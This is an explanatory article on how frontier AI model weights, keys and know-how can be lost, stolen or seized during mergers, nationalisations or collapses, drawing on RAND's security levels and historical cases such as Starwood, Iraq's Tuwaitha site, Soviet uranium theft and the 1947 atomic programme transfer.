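# Loss, theft or seizure of frontier AI during institutional handovers

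## What a handover of frontier AI involves

A handover of frontier AI occurs when control of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and of what is needed to build and run it, passes from one institution to another. One company may buy another, a government may take over a company's model, or a state may transfer its model to an international body. Handovers can also be unplanned, as when a lab goes bankrupt or its staff walk out. Each of these creates an exposure window, a period in which the change itself raises the risk that someone steals the model, loses track of it, or seizes it without a settled right to it.

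No complete frontier lab is publicly known to have been transferred to a state or an international body. The evidence on how such transfers go wrong therefore comes from partial cases in the AI industry and from older transfers of nuclear programmes, intelligence secrets and companies. Applying the older cases to AI requires some care, because anyone who gains access to an AI lab's main asset can copy it.

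### What changes hands

The main asset in a handover of frontier AI is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The handover also includes algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind the model), code, credentials and encryption keys, computing sites, staff and contracts. A new owner who is missing just one of these may be unable to run anything.

A language model turns incoming words into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and uses the result to produce the next piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the training text, and the finished weights are stored as a set of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security supplies much of the vocabulary used here, put the size of those files in the terabytes for a frontier model. It cited training costs of $78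 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that running cost, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are old, but they show why a thief would want the files, because someone who has the weights doesn't have to pay for training. The thief still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how the calculations connect, which RAND thinks an attacker might work out from the weights.

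Algorithmic insights are harder to contain than weights. A model's architecture contains far less information than its weights, many more employees need to know it, and RAND points out that an engineer can remember it after leaving. Access to code also spreads this knowledge within a company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI, who complained that anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects.

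Credentials let a person or a program use a system without possessing it. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI exposed a private access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them apparently trained on SpaceX or Tesla data. Anyone who found it could have queried those models without having a copy of their weights. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for exposed keys, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

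No one can use encrypted model weights without the key, including the new owner. A handover therefore has to include both the files and the keys, which may arrive separately.

Computing sites are the data centres where the model trains and runs, and a lab may own or rent them. Staff know how to operate everything else. Contracts cover rented sites, customers, licences and suppliers, and they also give outsiders access. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (Network Security Magazine, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key after Fireworks exposed it in 2026. The attacker copied data that Cursor shared with Fireworks, found more credentials in that data, and eventually planted a tampered software extension that stayed on Cursor's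 marketplace for about 11 hours. Whoever takes over a lab also takes over every key it has given to a supplier, and may not have a list of those keys.

### Why copying matters

Thieves steal computing hardware as they do other cargo. According to an NBC count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026), they have intercepted more than $100 million in computing and related gear on the road since the start of June 2026. Owners soon notice these thefts because the deliveries never arrive.

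A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and working. Unless somebody was watching the logs or the network traffic, the owner may learn of the theft late or never. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The owner also cannot recall the copy. xAI could cancel its leaked key, but a lab cannot disable a file on somebody else's machine, and deleting its own copy would harm only the lab. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, look for abuse and cut off users, but a thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without these safeguards.

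The defender's one advantage is that the weights take up terabytes, which take time to move. RAND treats this as a reason to think that labs can monitor or prevent copying. But a lab keeps its weights in more than one place, and a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. RAND considers five settings: training, research, the company's internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organisation's premises.

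### Loss, theft and seizure

Loss means the rightful holder can no longer use, find or account for the asset. For example, if a lab fails and the only engineer with the decryption key has left, the weights are still on the disks but the holder cannot use them.

Theft means an unauthorised party obtains a copy of the model, even if the original stays in place. A contractor who moves the files to the buyer's data centre and secretly sends a second copy elsewhere has stolen the model, although the buyer receives everything it paid for.

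Seizure means a party takes control by force, by legal power or on contested orders. Soldiers who occupy a data centre, for example, seize the model inside it. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among 38 routes to a lab's weights.

A handover can separate custody of a frontier AI system from authority over it. Custody is practical possession, meaning the ability to reach, copy, run or delete the weights. Authority is the recognised right to give orders about the system. A lab in normal operation has both, so the distinction hardly matters until control changes. When a lab goes bankrupt, a court may give authority to a trustee who has never logged in to the system, while custody stays with a cloud company and a handful of engineers whose pay has stopped. Those engineers could still copy the weights even if the trustee forbade it.

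### Kinds of handover

Frontier AI can pass from one company to another through a purchase, a merger or a hiring deal. In a purchase or merger, the buyer gains authority on the day the deal closes but takes custody more slowly, as engineers move files, accounts and keys across. In a hiring deal, one company hires another's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the firm. Both companies may then have the same know-how, and possibly the same weights.

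A transfer from company to state could be a purchase, a nationalisation or a compulsory order. A statute can move authority overnight, but the engineers, the rented computing sites and the keys would still be in private hands, and some staff might refuse to work for the new owner. However, a government has powers that a corporate buyer lacks. RAND mostly considers foreign states that work in secret, but it warns that labs will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

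If a state transferred a model to an international body, the new owner would answer to many governments. The body would need its own sites and engineers, because if it borrowed them from that state, the state would still have custody of the model after formally transferring it.

In an unplanned collapse, there is no agreed recipient. Bankruptcy is the obvious cause, but a mass resignation or a fight over who runs the company could have the same effect. People stop maintaining systems and paying bills before anyone has settled who is in charge. Real handovers may well combine these kinds. For example, a collapse could end in a sale, or a government could step in to prevent a collapse.

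### Attackers and security levels

How much protection a model needs during a handover depends on who might try to take it. RAND sorts attacking operations by their resources into five "operational capacities" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the capacity each should withstand.

| Attacker capacity | Operations it includes | Matching level | What RAND expects of a system at that level |
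|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced ones | SL1 | Can likely stop them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | SL2 | Can likely stop most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Can likely stop them |
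| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to run such operations more than 100 times a year | SL4 | Can likely stop most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

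Each capacity includes everything below it, and RAND describes the steps as thresholds on a continuum. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters for handovers because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and a change of owner gives insiders both motive and opportunity. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

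The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones. RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale also mainly measures resistance to intruders, so it is less useful when two parties both claim the right to give orders and one of them already has the keys.

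### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That finding depends on what counts as theft. RAND had already written in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recalled, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A leak can start with someone who had permission to hold the files, which may be why such cases are not counted as thefts. They would arguably count under the definition used here, since people without permission ended up with copies.

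Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, 1 October) that few cases of stolen weights are known, which is a looser statement than "none confirmed". The companies did not immediately comment. Their answers would be better evidence than anything now public, if they ever publish them.

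The closest thing to a new case came within weeks, at Fireworks AI. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered one on 6 October, and the other, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider hosting its research machines. Accounts of what the attackers reached differ. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil) reports that the company acknowledged access to "incomplete AI models" from a limited number of accounts, and Inc. Russia's summary of the company's statement lists model weights. If that summary is accurate, outsiders accessed someone's model weights in October 2026, though probably not a frontier lab's. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights are already public, so the sensitive files would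 be customers' own versions. Fireworks attributed the first attack to a financially motivated criminal group.

Much of what politicians call model theft is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and no weights leave the original lab. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, in The Straits Times, describes a House bill that targets distillation but is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the CISA and the FBI, the American agencies for signals intelligence, cyber defence and federal law enforcement, have warned about distillation. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated 20 November, attributes much of China's apparent progress to "capabilities extracted from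 American models".

RAND does count distillation among its routes to a model, so the usage isn't uniform. The difference between distillation and weight theft still matters for a handover, because a lab can tighten its defences against distillation while its model is in service but can't protect weights that have already been stolen. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attackers' average success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards.

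The labs do face espionage. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* covers the October arrest of an OpenAI employee over a recorder hidden in a conference room, though prosecutors charged him under a recording statute and not with stealing secrets. As of late November 2026, no confirmed theft of a frontier lab's weights appears to have become public since the December 2025 finding. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the House report of 20 November has a classified annex.

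## Why safeguards weaken during a change of control

A lab protects its model largely through routine. The same engineers use the same machines every day, so the security team knows roughly what normal activity looks like and has a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar login. A change of control disrupts this routine and can raise the risk of theft, even if the new holder eventually guards the model better than the old one. A hotel merger, the invasion of Iraq and the collapse of the Soviet Union offer ways to test this idea.

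### How a handover opens gaps

During a handover, both the old and new holders' engineers can reach the weights, because the old engineers have to keep their access until the new ones can manage alone. If each group has forty people with access, an attacker can try to trick or bribe any of eighty people, plus any contractors who help with the move. Two sets of machines also run side by side, sometimes for years. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023), a study of American hospital mergers, cites earlier research in which only a third of acquired hospitals had adopted the buyer's brand of medical records system within three years.

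The opposite mistake is to end the old security arrangements before the new ones are in place. A lab could make both mistakes in the same handover. Two engineering teams might have access to the weights while nobody monitors the alarms, because the old monitoring contract ended a week before the new one began.

Inventories, which record where each copy of the weights is, and access lists, which record who can reach them, become less reliable during a handover. Both are often a little wrong even in ordinary times, because researchers make working copies and employees change jobs, but the people who made the copies usually remember them. After a handover, those people may be gone. The move also adds temporary accounts and copies that someone has to remember to delete. A new holder who finds eleven copies where the inventory lists twelve can't tell whether somebody deleted, moved or stole the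 twelfth.

Joining the two networks before anyone has inspected them properly may also let an intruder who is already inside one reach the other. Inspection takes time, and there is pressure to skip it because staff can't work together until they can share files. Clement argues that combining two different information systems creates new vulnerabilities, even if both were sound beforehand.

Security staff may leave during a handover, and those who stay have to work on the transition as well as their usual duties. Clement points out that managers and IT teams have to divide their attention this way even before a merger closes. Replacements can read the logs, but they may not know which activity is normal, such as a large backup that a particular server sends every Tuesday.

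Security staff will also have far more activity to interpret during a move. Suppose a lab has an alarm for any transfer of more than a terabyte. If such transfers normally happen once a month, staff can investigate every alarm. During a move there might be 300 legitimate transfers in a month, so a theft would be one of 301 alarms. Staff who have just checked dozens of harmless alarms may close the next one without looking, or switch the alarm off until the move is over.

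### A simple model of the risk

The hazard rate is the yearly rate of theft, given that nobody has stolen the model yet. If H is the hazard rate added up over a period, the chance of theft in that period is 1 − exp(−H). For example, a constant rate of 2% a year for five years gives H = 0.10 and a 9.5% chance of theft. The formula suits model weights because a single theft is permanent.

In this illustrative example, the annual risk of theft is 2% with the present holder, 0.5% with the new holder, and 10% during the six-month move between them. Nobody has measured these rates for a frontier lab. If the model stays where it is for T years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.02T. If it moves, H is 0.05 for the move plus 0.005 × (T − 0.5) afterwards. The two totals are equal when 0.015T = 0.0475, about 3.2 years after the move starts. Until then, the transfer has made theft more likely overall. If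 the move takes three months, the break-even point comes after about 1.6 years.

| Years since the start of the move | Chance of theft if the model stays | Six-month move | Three-month move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

More generally, the break-even point is d × (m − n) / (p − n), where d is the length of the move in years and p, m and n are the rates under the present holder, during the move and under the new holder. Halving the length of the move therefore halves the wait. The wait also depends heavily on the new holder's actual rate. If that rate is 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, a six-month move takes 8.5 years to break even, and if the new holder is no better than the old one, the move never breaks even.

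These waits are long compared with the life of an AI model. On these numbers, a six-month move doesn't reduce the risk to a model that will be outdated in two years. The transfer could still be worthwhile for models that the new holder trains later.

Extra copies of a model reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of becoming unusable during a six-month move, and the theft rate is 10% a year for each copy. With one copy, the chance of loss is 5% and the chance of theft is 4.9%. With three copies, the chance that all become unusable falls to about 0.01%, but the combined theft rate triples, and the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 13.9%. These figures assume that the risks to each copy are independent. If all three copies need the same decryption key, losing it makes them all unusable. If the same administrator can already reach all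 three, the extra copies add less to the risk of theft.

### An intruder who came with the purchase

In July 2014 an attacker planted a web shell, a program that accepts commands over the internet, in the network of the hotel group Starwood. Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016 and didn't discover the attacker for another two years. The breach exposed about 339 million guest records. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Marriott £18.4 million. *Marriott penalty notice* (Simmons & Simmons, 2020) and *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (Stephenson Harwood, 2020), both by law firms, describe the breach based on the ICO's penalty notice.

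The attacker used the web shell to install remote-control software, collected passwords from the machines' memory and copied entire databases into export files. On 7 September 2018 the attacker finally set off an alarm, which covered only the tables holding payment card details. The contractor that ran the reservation database told Marriott the next day.

Marriott reviewed Starwood's security before the purchase but did not find the intruder. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the American consumer regulator alleges that the review even covered the failings behind an earlier Starwood breach. The ICO accepted that a company may not be able to examine a competitor in depth during a takeover, and confined its findings to the period from May to September 2018, after new European data protection rules took effect. By then Marriott had owned the network for well over a year and had made improvements,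 but it had still missed what the ICO called "relevant, easily detectable, deficiencies".

Marriott kept the two networks separate throughout that period, so the case doesn't show that joining networks leads to theft. The separation may have protected Marriott's own systems. Delay seems to have done more harm. Marriott had planned to retire Starwood's systems before the new rules took effect, but the date slipped to the end of 2018. The ICO rejected the argument that a system due for retirement needed less protection.

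Stephenson Harwood also report the ICO's view that Marriott could feasibly have logged the creation of export files. Mass exports were rare in normal business, so there would have been few false alarms. During a migration, engineers export whole databases every day, so the same logging would produce many false alarms.

The Starwood case shows that a buyer can inherit an intruder without knowing it. The purchase didn't cause the break-in, and Starwood had already failed to detect the attacker for two years before it changed owners. Simmons & Simmons date the attacker's database exports to between April 2015 and May 2016, before the deal closed. In the model above, the new holder's rate of 0.5% assumes that no intruder is in the system at handover. If one is, the new holder may start with a higher rate than the old holder appeared to have.

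### Unguarded sites in Iraq

In Iraq in 2003, the guards at a nuclear site left before their replacements arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been monitoring a store near the Tuwaitha research complex, south of Baghdad. According to IAEA (2003), the store held 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium, under seal since 1991. The inspectors left Iraq just before the American-led invasion, and then the Iraqi guards abandoned Tuwaitha. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), an American research group, asked at the time what had happened there in the days before American troops arrived and adequately secured the site.

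IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2003) describes the broken seals, missing containers and floor covered in uranium compounds that inspectors found when they returned in June. Looters had emptied about 200 containers, which suggests they wanted the containers more than the uranium. The inspectors recovered most of the material and estimated that at least 10 kg could have been dispersed, none of it very useful for weapons. They could make this estimate because they had checked the full inventory in December 2002.

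The losses at Al Qaqaa, an explosives plant, were far larger. In January 2003 the IAEA had verified the plant's stocks of HMX, RDX and PETN, high explosives that it monitored because of Iraq's former nuclear weapons programme. *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004) relays Iraq's admission that looters took about 195 tonnes of HMX, 141 tonnes of RDX and 6 tonnes of PETN after 9 April 2003, "due to lack of security". Iraq told the IAEA only in October 2004, about 18 months later, after a reminder that states had to report such losses.

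By then it was hard to establish what had gone missing and when. Albright and Hinderstein cite an IAEA spokeswoman who placed only 3 tonnes of the RDX at Al Qaqaa and 125 tonnes at another site, which leaves about 13 tonnes unexplained. The *Lawrence Journal-World*'s *Explosives disappear from Iraqi facility* quotes the American weapons inspector Charles Duelfer as saying that a US team found no sealed explosives at Al Qaqaa in May 2003. The looting therefore probably took place within weeks of the fall of Baghdad on 9 April, although an earlier removal would also fit the May inspection.

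Both sites support the idea that a gap between guards is dangerous, although the gap resulted from a war, not a planned transfer. They also show the value of a recent inventory, but only for things that a thief has to remove. Recounting a lab's copies of its weights after a similar gap wouldn't reveal whether someone had made an extra copy. The lab would need access logs that kept recording while the guards were away and were stored where intruders couldn't alter them.

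### Nuclear material after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up, much of its nuclear material stayed in the same buildings with the same staff. Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at Luch, a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. In a 1996 interview (Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, whose heading gets his first name wrong), he explains how he stole 1,538 grams of 90% enriched uranium between May and September 1992. His job was to weigh the uranium and account for it. The plant tolerated processing losses of about 3%, so by working neatly he could keep around 1% a month without anyone noticing. He carried it out in small vials through a gate without radiation detectors. Police caught him by chance when they stopped some neighbours he had met at the railway station, whom they suspected of stealing batteries.

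A handover that makes employees poorer or angrier can also expose weaknesses that did no harm before. The loss allowance and the missing detectors may well have been there before the collapse, but Smirnov's motive changed in 1992. Inflation had outrun his salary, and he hoped to make about $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove. "If not for the messed-up economy I would never have done this," he said. The plant had depended on the loyalty of well-paid staff, and nobody had strengthened its other safeguards when the pay lost its value.

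The Luch theft also weakens the argument that model weights are too large to steal unnoticed. Zaitseva and Steinhausler note that Smirnov took the uranium in amounts below the detection limits. Someone who copied a two-terabyte model over three and a half months, the length of Smirnov's theft, would move about 19 gigabytes a day, which might not trigger an alarm designed for large transfers.

Smirnov wasn't unusual. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) counts ten significant incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium from the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 1995. In most of them, an employee in financial trouble acted alone. Some thefts took months to come to light. Thieves stole 4.5 kg of enriched uranium from the Sevmorput naval shipyard in November 1993. The authorities recovered it the following June, after a suspect's brother asked a co-worker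 to help find a buyer.

The problem at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, was closer to the one in Iraq. A 1992 inventory listed about 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium at a physics institute there, but civil conflict kept inspectors away until 1997, when they found the institute abandoned and the uranium gone. As of 2002, its whereabouts were still unknown.

### Are the known cases typical?

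All these cases are known because something went wrong. A smooth handover doesn't lead to a fine or a letter to the Security Council, so these cases can show how safeguards fail but not how often. The record also leaves out thefts that nobody detected. Potter and Sokova think it very likely that there have been many more trafficking incidents than the known ones, and that the known cases are unrepresentative. Most of the thieves in the early cases were amateurs, perhaps because amateurs were easier to catch.

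To get a fair base rate, researchers would have to list handovers before looking at how they turned out, including planned ones such as the American atomic programme's move to civilian control in 1947. They would need to compare each organisation with similar ones that weren't changing hands, over the same length of time. They would also have to search equally hard for thefts in both groups and date each theft by when it happened, not when it was reported.

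The closest evidence comes from Clement's hospital study, which matches merger records with the data breaches that American hospitals had to report to the federal government from 2010 to 2022. It compares hospitals within a year of closing a deal, before or after, with those whose deals closed at least two years later. Because both groups eventually merge, the result should not simply reflect whatever makes a hospital a takeover target, though it depends on Clement's assumption that merger timing is close to random.

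The chance of a breach was about 3% in the comparison group and 6% in the two years around a merger. Hacking accounted for most of the difference, rising from 0.52% to 2.6%. Breaches from insider misconduct rose by around 30% from a base of 2.7%, but the data varied too much for the increase to be statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence against the risk of insider theft like that at Luch, because Clement's misconduct category also includes accidents, such as paper records recycled without being shredded.

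Hospitals involved in a deal were more likely to be hacked even before closing, when there were no joined systems to attack. In the year before closing, their chance of a hacking breach was 1.41%, against 0.14% in the comparison group. In the year after, when hospitals start to combine their systems, it was 1.19% against 0.38%. Clement's explanation is that news of a deal attracts hackers, who may reason that a hospital with the money to buy another can also pay a ransom.

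The increase could partly reflect older breaches uncovered by a buyer's checks, because the data record when hospitals reported breaches. The pattern may also not apply to AI labs, since hackers seeking a ransom behave differently from a state that wants to copy a model unnoticed. The increase was smaller in deals that involved publicly traded hospitals, which Clement attributes to better management. A well-run lab might therefore do better than average.

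The study provides little evidence about security in the long run. The American Hospital Association's *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure* argues that larger systems can afford better protection. The association has an interest in defending mergers, but its claim is compatible with Clement's result. In the illustrative model, too, the new holder is safer once the move is over.

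The hospital figures suggest that the model's six-month exposure window is too short. The fivefold rise in hacking matches the model's assumed jump from 2% to 10% a year, but it covers two years, starting a year before the deal closed. If a lab faced the higher rate for that long, the transfer would take about 12.7 years to reduce the total risk. If the rate only doubled, as it did for hospital breaches of all kinds, it would still take about 4.7 years.

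## The 1947 transfer of the American atomic programme

At midnight on 31 December 1946, the United States Army handed the programme that had built the atomic bomb to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A fair base rate would have to include planned handovers like this one, which took place under good conditions. Both sides belonged to the same government, a law had settled who would own what, and by the AEC's account production never stopped. A series of security scandals still followed, though most of the trouble had started under the Army.

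### How control passed

The Army had run the bomb project through the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. The Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946 transferred control of all atomic energy work to a commission of five civilians. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that Congress kept the wartime controls on information, so the transfer did not formally relax secrecy. President Truman named the commissioners on 28 October. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency.

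The Army kept the programme running while the commissioners learned about what they were to take over. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947), they left Washington on 12 November with Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District, held their first formal meeting the next day, and spent two weeks visiting the main sites. In December they worked out with the War Department how to transfer property, money, staff and contracts. Executive Order 9816 put the transfer into effect at midnight on 31 December.

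The order gave the AEC all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants, the patents, the technical information and the district's records. If the Secretary of War wanted to keep an item, he had to list it in writing, and if the AEC objected after looking into the matter, the President would decide. The order also required every government agency to give the AEC an inventory of the atomic property it held.

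The district had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and its contractors had more than 50,000. The AEC changed as little as it could. Civilian staff transferred to the AEC, officers stayed on loan, and everyone who came over was told to carry on as before. Nichols became acting deputy general manager. Thomas Jones, a former security officer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, became the general manager's special assistant for security. The Army's security rules stayed in force while the AEC reviewed them, and the FBI took on the background investigations that the Act required.

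The contractors stayed in place when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over on 1 January, but its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) records that one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, changed operators in May. Later that month, the chemical company Monsanto announced that it would stop running the Clinton Laboratories, also at Oak Ridge. The Senate did not confirm the commissioners until 9 April, more than three months after they had taken control. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC's early years, reports that by mid-May only one of the AEC's five field managers was at work and the agency still had no director of security. Army officers were temporarily running the sites at Chicago and at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State.

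### What the Army handed over

The programme had already suffered serious losses of staff before the AEC existed, as many scientists left Los Alamos for civilian life after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, the Army concluded that the laboratory could no longer, at least for a time, keep the implosion bomb ready for use. This bomb used plutonium and was the more complex of the two wartime designs. The Army still had the plutonium and the site, but not enough people who knew how to assemble a weapon.

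The implosion bomb also needed a steady supply of polonium, which started its chain reaction. Half of any stock of polonium decays in 138 days, so a halt in production could have made the existing weapons useless within months. The reactors that produced it were wearing out. In March 1946 the Army put one of the three at Hanford on standby and cut the power of the other two to make them last.

The scientists left because the war had ended, but waiting for the transfer probably made the losses worse. Groves at first expected to hand over soon after the war, so he tried only to hold things steady. He started making longer-range plans and improving the housing at Los Alamos only in early 1946, when he realised that the Army might be in charge for much longer. The Department of Energy lists a lack of direction alongside low morale among the reasons people left. The Atomic Energy Commission's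 *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) likewise attributes the departures to the "period of national uncertainty" that followed the war. The AEC had an interest in blaming the period before it took over, but Groves's change of policy supports its account. The risk of losing staff in this way began more than a year before control changed hands.

Groves also had doubts about some of the people who had stayed. On 14 November 1946, the day after the AEC's first meeting, he wrote to Lilienthal that he had cleared certain individuals despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". Wellerstein (2012) prints the letter in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Some had knowledge the project could not do without, and others had started work before anyone finished checking them. Groves now saw no reason to keep them. He did not name them, but said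 the FBI knew who they were.

Lilienthal replied on 4 December, according to Hewlett and Duncan's notes. He pointed out that Groves had kept many of these people long after Hiroshima and so evidently did not think them a critical hazard. Groves answered on 19 December that removing people took time and that their presence proved nothing. Wellerstein thinks each man was creating a record that would put the blame on the other. Groves denied this motive in 1954, testifying at a hearing on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, and said he had put the matter in writing to force Lilienthal to act. Both motives are plausible, but neither helped the AEC decide whom to trust.

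The transfer brought these inherited clearances to light, because Groves wrote his warning only when somebody else was about to become responsible for them. It also delayed a decision, because the AEC had to devise its own way of judging FBI reports and did not reach the last of the inherited cases until 29 July 1947. One case, at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, had been pending for months when the commissioners voted four to one to accept a review panel's advice and grant clearance.

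In late 1946 the AEC asked the Army for a complete inventory, including classified documents. The Army replied that it had none and could not finish one before the takeover, so the AEC reluctantly accepted inventories of weapons and fissionable material only. It therefore had a starting count of the items hardest to replace, but not of the classified documents, which anyone with access could copy.

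The AEC began an inventory of documents in July 1947. It identified more than 25,000 in the highest category of secrecy and more than 450,000 technical and scientific reports, and had inventoried about three quarters of the reports by the end of the year. It also had several million less secret papers to scan. The Army's objection looks reasonable given how long this took, because insisting on a full count would have delayed the transfer well into 1947. But the AEC waited six months to begin, and in that time its own staff produced more documents that it could not account for. The Army's records were incomplete before anyone planned a transfer. The problem came to light when the AEC made its request, and lasted longer because the AEC delayed the inventory.

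### The security crisis of 1947

In March 1946 two Army sergeants at Los Alamos, Alexander von der Luft and Ernest Wallis, took highly classified papers about weapons as souvenirs. The Army had checked both men carefully before posting them there in 1944, according to Time's *Atomic Souvenirs*. Nobody noticed for 13 months. On 30 April 1947 the FBI told the AEC that it had received a tip about missing documents, and a search of the files confirmed the loss. The FBI recovered the papers with help from von der Luft, by then a student at Princeton. Espionage did not seem to be involved.

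The sergeants took the papers nine months before the transfer, from a site under full Army control, so the AEC inherited this failure too. The handover didn't reveal the theft either; a tip did. A proper document inventory in December 1946 might have exposed the loss four months sooner.

Lilienthal heard about the recovered papers on 5 June 1947. The same day he learned that J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman, was about to publish an article in *Liberty* magazine attacking security at Oak Ridge. Thomas had visited Oak Ridge in February with an investigator from the House Un-American Activities Committee, and had somehow obtained information from the files of employees whom the AEC was having difficulty clearing.

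Of all the incidents in these years, the transfer most plausibly helped to cause this one. It happened within two months of the change, while the AEC still relied on Army staff and procedures at its sites. Walter Williams, who ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, never had time to trace how Thomas got the information, but he concluded that the AEC needed its own people in the key field posts. Afterwards the AEC let members of Congress visit only with approval from Washington, and without companions.

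Thomas claimed that Communist suspects had infested the plants, and he openly sought the programme's return to the Army, which six bills before Congress would have brought about. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the Republican chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, sent two investigators to Oak Ridge. They found dilapidated wartime fences, a shortage of guards and low morale at the Clinton Laboratories, but not the glaring failures that Thomas had described. They also thought that about fifteen employees at the laboratories should go. Lilienthal could say that he had inherited all these problems from Groves. This was true of the fences, although the AEC had by then had five months to repair them.

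On 9 July the *New York Sun* reported the theft of secret atomic data from Oak Ridge. Hewlett and Duncan suspect that its reporter had combined Thomas's article with scraps of information about the souvenirs and gossip about the Joint Committee's concerns. Hickenlooper denied the story, but to explain it he had to reveal that documents had gone missing from Los Alamos. By the next day, newspapers hostile to the AEC were reporting two thefts. The AEC couldn't flatly deny that papers were missing at Oak Ridge, because it had hundreds of thousands of classified documents there and no complete list of them.

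Lilienthal came to believe that Groves was talking to Thomas and the press. Hewlett and Duncan report this suspicion without settling whether it was right. Groves had agreed in January to act as a consultant to the AEC, and he was now a member of the Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed services dealt with it. On 14 July the commissioners told Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, that they could no longer work with Groves and wanted him replaced. Even if Lilienthal was wrong, the AEC had lost the trust of the person who knew most about its new property.

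The crisis eased on 22 July, when Lilienthal explained the state of the records to the Joint Committee. Documents were missing at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago, but staff had probably destroyed thousands of them without recording it. He said there was no evidence that anyone other than the two sergeants had illegally removed papers. This was an accurate account of what the AEC knew, but with records this poor, other thefts could have gone undetected.

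The attacks did speed up security improvements. The AEC hurried to appoint a security director for Oak Ridge and began its document inventory the same month. By the end of 1947 it had 3,100 guards. Only 1,000 of the 14,000 people who had applied to be guards at Los Alamos had qualified.

### Who should hold the bombs

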